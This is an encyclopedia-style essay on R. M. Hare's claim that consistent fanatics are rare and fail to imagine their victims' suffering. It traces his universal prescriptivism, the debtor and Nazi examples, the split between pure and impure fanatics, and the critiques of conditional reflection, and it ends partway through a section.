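# Hare's claim that consistent fanatics are rare and fail to imagine their victims' suffering

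## Moral judgements as universal prescriptions

R. M. Hare used his argument about fanatics to try to show that moral reasoning can persuade nearly everyone, including people who persecute others on principle. He gave the argument its final form in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that a persecutor who fully imagined his victims' suffering would acquire preferences against it, and that these would outweigh almost any ideal that moved him to persecute. On Hare's account, a persecutor who keeps his ideal has most likely reasoned badly, lacked facts or failed to imagine the suffering. The argument depends on a theory about the meaning of moral words, which Hare had been developing since the early 1950s.

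Hare (1919–2002) was a British philosopher who taught at Oxford for most of his career and moved to the University of Florida in 1983. He spent three and a half years of the Second World War as a prisoner of the Japanese, working for part of that time on the railway from Siam into Burma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an unpublished early paper in which Hare imagines an interpreter in such a camp, pleading with the commander not to send sick men out to work. The interpreter can only make plain to the commander what he would be choosing.

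That scene illustrates the problem Hare worked on. Each of us has to form our own moral opinions. Yet it matters which opinions we form, and we ought to reason about them as carefully as we can. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and Reason*, traced most of the quarrels in moral philosophy to people who kept one of these convictions and gave up the other. He thought he could keep both because moral judgements have two logical features. They are prescriptive, which leaves us free to form our own opinions, and universalizable, which lets us reason about them.

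### Prescriptivity

A prescription is a judgement used to tell someone what to do. Commands are the plainest kind, but Hare also counts advice, instructions and the resolutions people make for themselves. He formally defines a judgement as prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative. He also gives a more usable test, which Gale quotes in *Hare's Error*. By this test, a judgement is prescriptive if anyone who agrees to it aloud but then fails to act on it when the occasion comes must have agreed insincerely.

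Hare holds that the moral "ought" guides choice, as "better" does in his example of choosing between two hotels. If a friend says that one hotel faces the sea, you can agree and still book the other, since you may not care for a sea view. But if the friend says that the first hotel is better, and you agree but then book the second at the same price with nothing else to separate them, you did not mean what you said. Likewise, on his view, to accept "I ought to visit my mother" is to accept "Let me visit my mother".

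The obvious objection is that people often fail to do what they think they ought to do, yet seem sincere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare first replied that such people either cannot bring themselves to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense that no longer prescribes. By 1981 he conceded that backsliding sounds much odder with "must" than with "ought", and said that in rigorous moral reasoning we have to use "ought" as if it were "must". That looks more like a proposal for stricter usage than a description of actual usage. But it weakens the argument about fanatics less than one might expect, because a persecutor who falls back on the weakened "ought" can no longer claim that it guides his conduct.

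Prescriptivity also ties moral judgement to wanting. On Hare's view, sincerely accepting a prescription amounts to having a preference, and vice versa. He uses "preference" for any wanting, however strong or weak, that something should happen or not happen. Thirst is a preference, and so is a wish that strangers on another continent should live in peace. Because Hare treats judgements and wants as equivalent in this way, a person's wants can contradict his moral judgements, and the rest of the theory relies on this.

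### Universalizability

Universalizability requires anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case to make the same judgement about every case with the same universal properties, whoever occupies which role. A universal property is one that we can describe without naming any particular person, place or thing, such as being in debt to a neighbour. Being in debt to Hare does not qualify because the description names him. In Hare's view, people who judge two cases differently while admitting that the cases share all their universal properties contradict themselves, much as they would if they called one of two identical tomatoes red and said the other was not.

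Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) gives an everyday example in *Logic, Facts and Representation*. Suppose I think that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam. Then I must also think that I ought to do so if I am ever in exactly his circumstances, with his income, beliefs and desires. I may be excused now if I am poorer than Fred, but not simply because I am me.

A universal moral principle can be of any length and include any detail, so long as it contains no names and no words like "me". "Never kill people except in self-defence" is as universal as "Never kill people", only more specific. The cases a principle covers may also be imaginary. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) uses this point to answer the objection that no two situations or people are ever exactly alike. Even if that is true, we can always describe a second situation exactly like the first except that the people have changed places, and our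 judgement has to hold there too.

Alasdair MacIntyre objected that many real moral judgements fail this requirement. A pacifist may say that he ought to stay out of the war yet refuse, on moral grounds, to condemn responsible people who fight. MacIntyre concluded that Hare had taken a rule of liberal politics, that everyone should be judged by the same standard, and written it into the meaning of "moral". Don Locke answered, in the exchange that LeMasters reconstructs in *Hare on Universalizability*, that judging an act wrong is different from blaming the person who does it, so the pacifist can think the soldier mistaken without blaming him. Or the pacifist may think that a person's own sincere conviction settles what that person ought to do, which is itself a universal principle, though it prescribes different acts to people with different convictions. This reply seems right as far as it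 goes. Locke himself complained that the requirement is trivial, since it amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. Hare could grant much of this, since he said himself that no substantive moral conclusion follows from universalizability alone. The requirement starts to constrain moral judgements when the person judging must also want what he prescribes.

### The debtor case

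Hare's standard demonstration comes from *Freedom and Reason*, and he adapted it from a parable in Matthew's gospel. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors imprison debtors who do not pay, and B would like to imprison A. If B merely says "I will", there may be no argument to make against him. Hare's argument starts when B tries to say that he ought to imprison A.

1. B considers the judgement "I ought to put A in prison, because he won't pay me."
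2. Since the judgement is universalizable, it commits him to a principle: anyone in B's position ought to imprison a debtor who won't pay.
3. C stands to B exactly as B stands to A. So C ought to put B in prison.
4. Since "ought" is prescriptive, B must now accept "Let C put me in prison."
5. B very much wants to stay out of prison and cannot sincerely accept this. So he cannot accept the judgement he started with.

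B has tried out a moral principle, followed it to a consequence he can't accept, and dropped it. Hare compares this to the discipline of any rational inquiry.

B can no longer consistently say that he ought to jail A, but it does not follow that he ought to leave A alone. He could still say that morality is indifferent on the point, or decline to make any moral judgement about it. Hare accepted Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is", so he does not deduce a moral conclusion from the fact that B dislikes prisons. B's dislike stops him from assenting to one prescription, and consistency then requires him to reject the moral judgement that entails it.

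The argument needs four things: facts, such as what happens to people in debtors' prisons; the logic of "ought"; inclination; and imagination, along with a readiness to use it. Inclination is needed because if B had not minded what happened to himself or anyone else, nothing in steps 1 to 4 would have troubled him. Hare warns that imagination can do harm without the others. A vindictive man who vividly pictures his victim's misery but feels no need to universalize may enjoy it more.

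### If B owes nothing

Hare's argument depends on whether B can prescribe his own imprisonment in a case like A's, not on whether C would retaliate by doing to B whatever B does to A. C may never hear how B treated A, and need not even exist. If B did fear C, that fear would be a prudential worry with no place in a moral argument.

Even if there were no C and B had never borrowed money, his principle would still cover every case of the same kind, including the imaginary case in which B is the debtor who cannot pay. "I ought to put A in prison" would still imply something like "Let my creditor put me in prison, if I am ever in A's situation." B is hardly more likely to mean this than he was to mean "Let C put me in prison."

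Hare also uses the imaginary case to rebut a common excuse. B might say that he may jail A because A is black, while C may not jail B because B is white. Hare then asks B about a case in which B is black and the other two are white. If an opponent still insists that skin colour itself matters, Hare describes a new bacillus that turns white skins black and black skins white, then asks whether he still thinks colour is enough once he may catch the disease himself. The principle "White people may oppress black people" contains no names, so its wording is universal, but it is hard to actually want it followed whichever colour one turns out to have.

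LeMasters notes how carefully Hare phrases the question. Hare asks what B says now, in his own person, about a case in which he is the one going to jail. If Hare instead asked what B would say in A's place, B could reply that he would no doubt complain, but that he isn't in prison and has no complaint now. B's answer to Hare's question has to be a preference he has today about a situation that may never arise. Hare explained only later how people come to have such preferences and how strong they must be, using a principle that the philosopher Allan Gibbard named conditional reflection.

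The test is logically just as strict whether or not B has debts, but it is probably less persuasive when he has none. Hare thought B would find it easier to stand on principle when his own debts were only imaginary, and relied on getting him to picture the prisoner's position properly.

### Preference utilitarianism and the two levels

In steps 1 to 5, B's refusal works as a veto, which causes a problem once we consider everyone's position. B as debtor does not want to go to prison, but B as creditor does not want to go unpaid. If prison is the only way to make A pay, then leniency also requires something that somebody in the case would refuse. A judgement that holds whichever role one occupies has to decide between these wants. By the time of *Moral Conflicts*, Hare had concluded that we can accept only the judgement that does best, on balance, for all the parties, and that universal prescribing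 therefore leads to the same judgements a utilitarian would make.

Hare came to hold preference utilitarianism, which he defended at length in 1981. On this view, the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, with equally strong preferences counting equally. In the debtor's case, this means weighing A's aversion to prison against B's wish for his money, and including the effects of the practice of jailing debtors on other lenders and borrowers. An older form of utilitarianism adds up pleasures instead. The two can disagree, as they do over an imaginary machine that feeds its user a stream of delightful illusions. If most of us would rather live an ordinary life than be plugged in, Hare's version counts that preference, even though the machine would give us more pleasure. It also counts moral ideals, as preferences about how everyone should live. Critics have disputed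 whether all this follows from the logic of "ought". *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal 2019) concludes that a more modest version of the argument constrains moral judgements but does not yield utilitarianism on its own.

Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking, and did not expect people to reason like this in everyday life. Intuitive thinking is everyday reliance on simple learned principles, such as keeping promises and not lying. We need these principles because we are short of time and because, when we calculate, we "cook" the results in our own favour. Someone without them would be like a driver who had to keep working out afresh how to use the wheel and the brake. But the principles can conflict, as when a father has promised his children a picnic on the river and a lifelong friend from Australia turns up with one afternoon to see Oxford. Critical thinking,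 which is full reasoning from facts and logic, settles such conflicts and decides which simple principles are worth teaching. It must not appeal to moral intuitions, since those are what is in question. The argument about fanatics takes place wholly at the critical level, so Hare cannot answer a persecutor by pointing to the horror that decent people feel at persecution. The persecutor has feelings of his own, brought up in him just as firmly.

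Hare can ask the persecutor to change places with his victim, but the debtor case shows how that might fail. The argument depended on step 5, where B found that he could not accept "Let C put me in prison." Suppose B can accept it, because he believes that everyone who doesn't pay their debts deserves prison, himself included, and he is willing to go. He has used "ought" prescriptively and universally, he has the facts right, and he has claimed no exemption. Hare calls someone a fanatic if he holds to an ideal in this way, however much it harms others or himself. In *Freedom and Reason* Hare admitted that logic cannot stop such a person, even one whose ideal would require his own death in a gas chamber if he turned out to be a Jew. He thought it enough that hardly anyone would take this position if they understood what it involved. On Rønnow-Rasmussen's reading, the theory therefore allowed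 moral disagreements in which neither side had made a mistake of logic or fact, and Hare meant *Moral Thinking* to rule them out.

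## What Hare means by a fanatic

The creditor who would go to prison himself for the sake of his principle is a mild example of what Hare calls a fanatic. His main example was the Nazi. Hare thought we would never understand fascism until we saw how a fascist's aims differ from a selfish man's. A selfish man wants something for himself, while Hare's extreme fascist thinks a certain kind of society ought to exist everywhere, whether or not other people want it, and even if he stops wanting it himself.

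Hare describes the difference in terms of interests and ideals. A person has an interest in whatever he wants or may come to want, and in whatever would help him get it. He has an ideal if he thinks one kind of thing pre-eminently good within some larger class, as the Nazis thought of one kind of person and one kind of society. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare takes morality to include both pursuing ideals and reconciling people's interests. The debtor case involved only interests. Hare now needed an argument to offer someone who tramples on other people's interests in pursuit of an ideal, and he wrote that it would be a scandal if no argument could reach such a person.

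The philosopher Quassim Cassam, in *Fanaticism*, finds two conditions in Hare's definition. The fanatic is willing to trample on other people's interests and ideals, and is also willing to sacrifice his own interests. Hare contrasts the fanatic with the liberal, who may hold his ideals just as dear and may try to persuade others to share them. But the liberal wants everyone to be free to pursue their own ideals and interests as long as they don't stop others from doing the same, so he must not impose his ideals by law or any other compulsion.

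### Hypocrites, amoralists and zealots

Cassam points out that a man who forces his will on others but would give up nothing himself is a bully rather than a fanatic. If he also uses moral language to justify his conduct, he is a hypocrite, and the argument from the debtor case works against him.

Carvalho de Oliveira (2021), in *Fanático moral*, imagines three peoples. The Alphas enslave the Betas, and the Betas enslave the Gammas. The Betas complain to the Alphas that slavery splits up families and works people to death, and the Alphas are persuaded and stop. The Gammas then put the same argument to the Betas, who ignore it. The Betas are in effect following the principle "Do what is best for the Betas", which is not universal because it contains a name. If they had followed "Every people should do what is best for itself" instead, they would have had no complaint against the Alphas. A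 fanatical Beta would have to believe that some feature of the Gammas makes them fit for slavery, and agree that he and his children should be enslaved if they turned out to have it.

Carvalho de Oliveira thinks a similar argument also works against the Nazi. If Nazis may persecute Jews in the name of an ideal, anti-Nazis may persecute Nazis in the name of theirs. This seems to get the Nazi's principle wrong. He holds that Jews ought to die, not that anyone may persecute anyone in the name of an ideal. He can apply his principle to every case, including his own, without permitting his enemies to persecute Nazis.

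The amoralist adopts the creditor's two remaining ways out as a general policy. He either makes no moral judgements or judges only that nothing is morally required. As Lebon explains in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Hare conceded in 1981 that logic allows both courses, but argued that they are imprudent. Neither is much use to a fanatic, because he wants to say that the Jews ought to die and that other people ought to help, and both courses rule out such judgements.

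Zeal alone does not make someone a fanatic. A doctor who ruins her health nursing people through an epidemic sacrifices herself for a cause without trampling on anyone. People who refuse to bend on a principle may not be fanatics either. Cassam borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who calls a compromise "rotten" if it sets up or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation. A principled person rejects rotten compromises but will accept many others, especially for the sake of peace, while a fanatic, Cassam says, thinks all compromises are rotten.

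### The Nazi who learns that he is Jewish

In *Freedom and Reason* a liberal asks a Nazi whether he would still favour exterminating all Jews if he found out that he was a Jew himself. Most people who call for extermination would presumably falter at this point, as the creditor did when he thought about prison. The fanatical Nazi answers that he would then deserve to die. He accepts that if someone gave him irrefutable proof that he and his family were Jewish, he would have to go to the death camps and take his family with him. He may even claim to be morally superior to the liberal, who abandons his principles when they conflict with his own interest in an imaginary case.

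Universalizability makes no difference to this Nazi. Norton (1977), in *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?*, traces this to a difference between ideals and interests. The creditor's desire for his money was not universal in itself, so universalizing it could bring it into conflict with his other desires. An ideal, however, is already universal. The Nazi thinks that Jews ought to die, whoever they are, so universalizing his ideal does not change it.

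Hare admitted that logic leaves this escape open, and relied on his belief that "hardly anybody is going to take it with his eyes open". To have his eyes open, the Nazi must know the relevant facts and be able to distinguish them from value judgements that look like facts, such as the claim that Jews are corrupting the nation. He must also be able to imagine the position of the people he would kill, and understand what he is doing when he makes a moral judgement. Norton complains that Hare relies on "fortunate contingent facts" in place of a moral argument. This fairly describes Hare's 1963 position, since the rarity of such Nazis gives the Nazi himself no reason to change his mind.

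Hare thought the few true fanatics could do little damage on their own, but that they could persuade other people to act like fanatics by leaving out relevant facts, spreading falsehoods, or stirring up emotions that make it harder to imagine what others suffer. On this view, a movement like Nazism has a small core of people who would die for the ideal if they turned out to be Jews, and a much larger following who have never seriously asked themselves whether they would. Hare hoped moral philosophy could help the followers, since people who understand how moral arguments work are harder to deceive.

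### Pure and impure fanatics

Hare later sorted fanatics by what, if anything, has gone wrong in their thinking. An impure fanatic has at least one of three defects:

- he reasons badly;
- he has the facts wrong, either about what the people affected want or about what his policy will lead to;
- he cannot put himself in those people's place in any meaningful way.

If he overcame the defect, he would probably find that he could not sincerely prescribe his ideal and would give it up. A pure fanatic has none of these defects and still keeps his ideal.

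*Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas 2019) takes a case from a Boston medical journal that shows how factual beliefs matter to Hare's account. Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier in a Massachusetts village in the late 1870s, came to believe that God was testing him as he had tested Abraham. He stabbed his daughter to death while she slept, sure that she would rise again on the third day. By Hare's standards Freeman is an impure fanatic, because he justified the killing by a false belief about what would follow. But when the third day passed, he was not troubled at all. He explained that "day" had its scriptural sense and that he did not know how long such a day was. So calling a fanatic impure means that his position contains a mistake, but it doesn't mean that anyone will be able to talk him out of it.

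Hare divides pure fanatics by whether their ideal agrees with what a utilitarian would prescribe. Carvalho de Oliveira finds an early form of this division in a 1963 example about the sanctity of contracts. One man insists on strict enforcement because he thinks laxity would cause losses that outweigh any gain in a particular case. Another insists on it because he thinks justice requires it, whatever the consequences. They might support the same laws and jail the same debtors, but presumably only the first would change his mind if the losses turned out to be small.

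Calling the man who worries about losses a fanatic is a little odd. A clearer and more disturbing case is the pure fanatic whose ideal agrees with utilitarianism because he wants it so much that satisfying him counts for more than sparing his victims. Neither man threatens Hare's claim that facts and logic lead everyone to utilitarian conclusions. The threat comes from someone who knows all the facts, makes no mistake in reasoning and still rejects the utilitarian answer.

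The terms "pure" and "impure" probably date from 1981. Carvalho de Oliveira credits them to *Freedom and Reason* but cites no passage there in which Hare uses them, and says that Hare explicitly divided pure fanatics further only in *Moral Thinking*. But Hare was already separating pure fanatics from impure ones in 1963, when he wrote about the few who hold a terrible ideal with their eyes open and the many whom they mislead.

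### What Hare claimed in 1981

Chapter 10 of *Moral Thinking* supports two statements that seem to disagree about whether pure fanatics can exist, because the statements are about different people. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, a review of the book, discusses the pure fanatic who is able and willing to think critically but holds opinions inconsistent with utilitarianism. According to Munzer, Hare argues that this person is "not even a theoretical possibility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a creditor who would really rather go to prison himself than see debtors treated leniently, and calls him "possible, but improbable".

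In section 10.4, Hare writes that a fanatic could make difficulties for his theory only if the fanatic were fully informed, logically impeccable and able to reject its utilitarian prescriptions. Hare then argues that such a fanatic could not reject them. Unlike the amoralist, this fanatic accepts the logic of the moral words. In chapters 5 and 6 of the book, Hare argues from that logic to utilitarianism, and he takes each step to depend only on the concepts involved, like the step from "He is a bachelor" to "He is unmarried". Hare concludes of this fanatic that "if the steps really are all conceptual, he cannot refuse them".

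In section 10.6 Hare confronts the pure fanatic with a dilemma. If the fanatic's ideal, together with the support it has from people who share it, is too weak to outweigh the preferences of everyone it would harm, he has to stop prescribing it universally. If it is strong enough, utilitarianism requires putting it into practice, and the fanatic is following Hare's theory rather than defying it. Hare allows that such a person could exist in theory, but thinks it unlikely that anyone's preferences are so strong.

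Hare holds that no one can get the facts and the logic right and still reject the utilitarian answer. He also holds that a fanatic's ideal could turn out to be that answer, but that this is improbable. Munzer reports the first claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the second. If a fanatic's ideal did turn out to be the utilitarian answer, everyone else who reasoned correctly would have to agree with him, since they too would have to count his preference at its full strength.

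Hare's impossibility claim is conditional, as the "if" in his sentence shows. He allows that someone might claim to have considered everything and still want the Jews dead, but he holds that anyone who claims this has made a mistake somewhere or has stopped using "ought" as a moral word. If any step in chapters 5 and 6 fails, the kind of Nazi Hare described in 1963 is possible again.

Hare was able to make the stronger claim after two changes to his theory. In 1963 he kept ideals and interests apart and had no common scale for comparing them. In a later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1972, he treats an ideal as a universal preference, whose weight depends, like that of any other preference, on its strength and the number of people who share it. On this view, someone who lets their own ideal override stronger or more widespread preferences is a kind of egoist,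 however selfless they feel. *Moral Thinking* then added the claim that nobody can fully know what it is like to suffer as another person does without acquiring an equally strong preference about being in that person's position.

In Hare's 1963 account, the Nazi could have rejected his own principle but chose not to, and Hare had no further argument against him. After the 1981 changes, the Nazi's consent no longer decides the matter. He has to weigh the preferences of all his victims, and he can't waive those preferences on their behalf.

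To get this result, Hare had to make a stronger claim about the logic of moral language than he had before. In 1963 he thought his account of moral language was consistent with utilitarianism, but denied that anyone could establish substantive moral judgements by appealing to how words are used. By 1981 he seemed to think the account implied utilitarianism. Carvalho de Oliveira describes this thesis as widely rejected, and quotes Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, who concluded that a tight case for preference utilitarianism would need more than the analysis of concepts.

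A fanatic would probably also object to calling his ideal a preference. He may believe that it comes from God or natural law, or that it is self-evident, and that its authority does not depend on how much anyone wants it. Carvalho de Oliveira thinks a fanatic could try to escape Hare's argument this way, but would first have to show that there are moral facts. Hare thought there were none. If Hare was wrong, a fanatic could admit that other people's preferences outweighed his own and still say that his ideal was true. Hare's case against fanatics therefore depends on his rejection of moral facts as well as on his analysis of "ought".

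### John Brown and the abolitionists

By 1981 Hare had also said explicitly that a fanatic's ideal need not be a bad one. "One may be fanatical about moral opinions even when they are sound ones," he wrote. A person is a fanatic because of his attitude to his principles, whatever their content. An opponent of slavery could therefore be a fanatic, and defenders of slavery often said that its opponents were. In 1836 John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that the abolitionists were waging a war of "religious and political fanaticism".

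John Brown is the hardest case. *What's so bad about fanaticism?* (Katsafanas, 2024) recounts that in 1856 Brown and his sons killed five supporters of slavery after knocking on their doors and pretending to be lost travellers. In 1859 he led a raid on the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start an uprising that would free the slaves. Eighteen people died. On the day of his execution he wrote that only blood would purge the country of its crimes.

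Cassam would not call someone a fanatic for fighting slavery, because he defines fanatics partly by the content of their ideals. His fanatics pursue "perverted" (morally objectionable) ideals, have unwarranted contempt for other people's ideals, are pathologically uncompromising, and regard their own ideals as beyond doubt. Cassam thinks Hare was also assuming in 1963 that fanatics have perverted ideals, and Hare's use of that phrase when writing about fascists gives this some support.

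Cassam's main example is William Lloyd Garrison, whose wing of the abolitionist movement proudly called itself fanatical. The political scientist Joel Olson accepts that description and argues that fanaticism was an effective political tactic against slavery. Cassam replies that these abolitionists misdescribed themselves. Garrison was a pacifist who admitted to being unsure of some of his opinions and invited people to change his mind. He hoped to persuade slaveholders by appealing to their consciences, and would work with people who disagreed with him as long as he didn't have to give up a principle. Cassam calls him a radical. On this evidence, Garrison was not a fanatic by Hare's 1981 definition either, and we can tell this from his attitude alone, without judging whether his cause was good.

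Katsafanas makes a general argument against Cassam's definition. If two people think and behave in exactly the same way, but one pursues a good end and the other a bad one, it seems arbitrary to call only one of them a fanatic. We use the same words for stubbornness or cruelty whether the cause is good or bad, because these words describe the person. Katsafanas also rejects Heather Battaly's much wider definition, which covers anyone with a passionate obsession, including birdwatchers and baseball fans. Even a starving person looking for food would meet it. Birdwatchers would rarely meet Hare's definition, since they seldom trample on other people's interests.

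The end of slavery presumably satisfied much stronger preferences than it frustrated, so Brown's ideal agrees with what a utilitarian would prescribe, though it doesn't follow that his killings did. Whether he was a fanatic in Hare's sense depends largely on why he held that ideal. If he held it because of what slavery did to people, and would have listened to evidence about the harm his methods caused, he was a zealous man with a just cause. If he would have held to it however much anyone suffered, he was a fanatic, even though his ideal was right. When asked whether he considered himself an instrument in the hands of Providence, Brown answered "I do", which suggests fanaticism but doesn't prove it.

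Katsafanas agrees with Hare that the fault lies in the fanatic and not in the cause, but he looks for it in the fanatic's psychology. He calls the wholehearted commitment of someone like Nelson Mandela "devotion" and treats fanaticism as a pathological form of it. In his 2019 paper, the fanatic has sacred values that he must treat as unconditional to preserve his psychological unity, feels threatened when others don't accept them, and identifies with a group that shares them.

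Hare's pure fanatic need not have any of these traits, or even the certainty that other writers expect. Cassam says that there is no such thing as a doubtful fanatic, and Katsafanas lists rigid certainty among the features on which most accounts agree. The pure fanatic has examined his ideal with full knowledge of the facts and has imagined what it would do to each of his victims. Hare needs this figure to test a claim about the logic of moral words. Most of the people whom others call fanatics would be impure by his standards, so evidence about how they think is little help in judging whether pure fanatics exist.

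William Wilberforce, who led the British campaign against the slave trade, told the House of Commons in 1816 that if a fanatic was someone "feelingly alive to the sufferings of my fellow-creatures", he was an incurable one. In Hare's sense of the word, a person who lacks that sensitivity is more likely to be a fanatic.

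## What it takes to imagine being the victim

The interpreter who pleads with the camp commander comes from "Moral Objectivity", which Hare wrote in 1949–50. He asks the commander to visualise what each option will bring about, which is a matter of ordinary facts about sick men and heavy labour. He doesn't claim that sending sick men to work on the railway has a special property of wrongness. After that he has no argument left. "I can only leave him to choose," Hare writes in the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

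On this early view, the commander could picture the men collapsing at work, see exactly what he was choosing, and still decide that he ought to give the order. By 1981 Hare thought that a complete picture would change what the commander wanted. If he fully knew what the work would be like for the men, he would already have a preference, as strong as theirs, against having to do it in their condition. He could still give the order, but he couldn't sincerely say that he ought to unless something he wanted outweighed that preference and all the others he had acquired in the same way.

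Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, calls this new premise the Knowledge Requirement and considers it the most dramatic change in Hare's theory. Hare had previously claimed to get everything he needed from the logic of the moral words. The new premise is about what it is to know another person's situation, and Hare's case against the fanatic now depends largely on it.

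### Two ways of changing places

"Imagine yourself in his position" is ambiguous. Suppose I love cold water and am thinking of pushing a friend into a lake. I can imagine being pushed in myself, still loving cold water, and conclude that it would be fun. Or I can imagine being my friend, who hates the cold and panics when his head goes under. The philosopher C. C. W. Taylor drew this distinction in a 1965 paper that Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses. He also distinguished both from imagining what someone else feels without imagining anything about oneself.

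Hare's argument requires me to imagine being another person. Rabinowicz (2009) writes in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* that I have to imagine having their body, character, beliefs, emotions and desires, as well as being in their situation. Hare says explicitly that this includes their motives.

The Nazi in *Freedom and Reason* passes only the easier test, which is to imagine being a Jew while keeping his Nazi ideal. When the liberal asks him what should happen if he turned out to be a Jew, the Nazi imagines a committed Nazi who learns that his grandparents were Jewish and goes to his death agreeing with the sentence. He may imagine the gas chamber in detail and accept it, much as a believer might accept martyrdom. But the people he wants to kill do not agree with the sentence. To imagine being one of them, he has to imagine thinking that the Nazi ideal is insane,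 wanting to live, and wanting his children to live. His willingness to die for an ideal he still holds is not evidence of what he would accept after imagining that.

The two readings differ on whether the Nazi keeps his ideal when he imagines being the victim. If he keeps it, nothing in the imagined situation opposes it. If he has to give it up there, he holds it only as the person doing the imagining, and he has to weigh it against what he learns about the victim.

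Before the persecutor can imagine what his victims go through, he has to learn it from what they say and do, from his own memories, and from the similarity between their bodies and his. Hare warns that imagination is a common source of error, since we can just as easily imagine experiences that other people don't have. He admits that this account assumes an answer to the sceptic who doubts that other people have minds, but he points out that almost every part of philosophy assumes the same.

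The persecutor must also do more than believe the facts. Rønnow-Rasmussen prefers the word "representation", because people hold many beliefs that they rarely call to mind. A camp official may believe that the prisoners are starving the way he believes that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, without thinking about it. Full representation means holding another person's situation in mind so completely that one grasps what it is like to be that person, with that person's preferences. Hare's imaginary "archangel", who has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, can do this perfectly, but humans can only approximate it.

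### From suffering to a preference

Hare distinguishes pain from suffering. Someone can be in pain and not mind, if the pain is slight or if a lobotomy has cut the connections to the frontal lobes of their brain. But nobody can suffer without wanting the suffering to stop, although they may want something else more. So anyone who knows that a person is suffering knows something about that person's preferences. Hare thinks that anyone who knows what the suffering is like must also know what it is like to want it to stop.

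The whole step from knowing about a victim's suffering to having a reason to stop it then goes like this:

1. Before the persecutor can rationally judge that he ought to persecute, he must take account of the relevant facts, including what it will be like for the victim.
2. To know what it will be like for her, he must represent to himself being in her situation, with her preferences.
3. She is suffering, so he learns that in her situation he would strongly prefer the treatment to stop.
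4. If someone fully knows that he would have a certain preference in a hypothetical situation, he now has an equally strong preference about that situation.
5. So he now prefers, as strongly as she does, that the treatment should stop if he is ever in her situation.
6. "I ought to do this to her" is universalizable, so it also prescribes the treatment for the situation in which he is the victim. He therefore has a preference against something he is prescribing.

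Step 4 is the principle of conditional reflection. Hare approved of Gibbard's 1988 reconstruction of the argument, remarking that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right" (quoted in Daskal). Hare introduced the principle by comparing two statements. The first is that if I were in a given situation, I would want something with a certain strength. The second is that I now want it, just as strongly, for the case where I am in that situation. Hare holds that I can't know the first, and know what being in that situation would be like, unless the second is true. He calls this a conceptual truth, at least in the sense of "know" that moral thinking demands.

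Rønnow-Rasmussen illustrates the principle with opera. Suppose I dislike opera but imagine being in the situation of someone who longs to hear *Rigoletto*. According to Hare, I will then want *Rigoletto* to be played in the case where I am that person, and want it as much as he does. I can still dislike opera and avoid it, because my new preference is only about the hypothetical case.

The persecutor's new preference is equally limited and isn't sympathy for the woman in front of him. Without step 6 he could say that he would certainly hate this treatment if he were her, but that he isn't her. The vindictive man who enjoys picturing his victim's misery can go on enjoying it as long as he makes no moral judgement about what he is doing. Universalizability is needed to connect the hypothetical case with the actual one, and the persecutor must then still weigh his new preference against his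 ideal.

The argument works best for suffering, because suffering is felt. But the victims also want things that they may not be feeling at any given moment, such as to see their children grow up and to have their language survive them. Hare says that if I don't feel a preference as intensely as the other person does, I haven't fully represented his situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this overlooks preferences that show themselves only in how people think and act. If there is nothing it is like to have a certain preference, imagining the other person's situation vividly can't be how I come to share it. This matters for the Nazi, because an argument that covered only felt suffering would count against the cruelty of the camps but might not count against exterminating people painlessly in their sleep.

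### Why "I" has to prescribe

Conditional reflection seems to conflict with one of Hare's oldest principles, that no prescription follows from facts alone. It is a fact that the victim wants to live, and also a fact that I would want to live if I were her. If knowing such facts logically commits me to a preference, and having a preference amounts to accepting a prescription, then a prescription does seem to follow from facts.

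To solve this problem, Hare suggested that the premises already contain a prescription, because the word "I" is partly prescriptive. When I think of the person about to go to the dentist as myself, I already have an aversion to what I believe he will feel. On this view, calling someone "I" partly expresses a concern that he get what he wants. So if I seriously think "if I were that prisoner", I already want the prisoner, to some extent, to get what he wants. Hare therefore does not have to derive a preference from a bare fact.

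A man who says "The person they will torture tomorrow is me" and has no feelings about it is certainly odd, but that may be because people care about themselves, not because of what "me" means. Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that Hare's suggestion also conflicts with Hare's own account of prescribing. To prescribe is to tell someone to make something the case, and a person who says "If I were in that situation, I would want to escape" isn't telling anyone to do anything. Replying to an objection from the philosopher John Searle, Hare had agreed that someone who says "If this is good, then..." isn't commending anything. It is hard to see why "I" should keep its prescriptive force in an "if" clause when "good" loses its commending force there.

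Rønnow-Rasmussen adds an objection that he credits to Ingmar Persson. Even if "I" does express concern, a speaker could choose to use it in a purely descriptive sense. Hare could hardly reject this move, since he advised people who disliked the values built into certain words to keep using those words but treat them as descriptive. A fanatic could likewise talk about "the person I would be in that case" without expressing any concern for him.

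Hare also leaves unclear how much concern "I" expresses. In one place he says only that we express considerably more concern for the person we call "I" than for other people, but step 4 needs a preference exactly as strong as the victim's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the opposite worry. If calling Napoleon "I" committed me to endorsing all his wishes outright, I could never prescribe that men like Napoleon should lose their battles, because I would want him to win in the case where I am Napoleon. Hare needs the word to commit me to giving Napoleon's wishes their full weight without letting them settle the matter, and it would be surprising if its ordinary meaning fit his theory so precisely.

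### Preferences that we understand but don't share

Chappell (2008), in *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism*, thinks conditional reflection is false, though someone who doubts Hare's account of "I" may still find it plausible for other reasons. "In that situation I would want P" describes an attitude I would have inside an imagined situation, while "I now want P for that situation" describes the attitude I take to it from outside. We easily keep the two apart with beliefs. I can imagine a situation in which I believe that the earth is flat, without now believing that the earth is flat in that situation.

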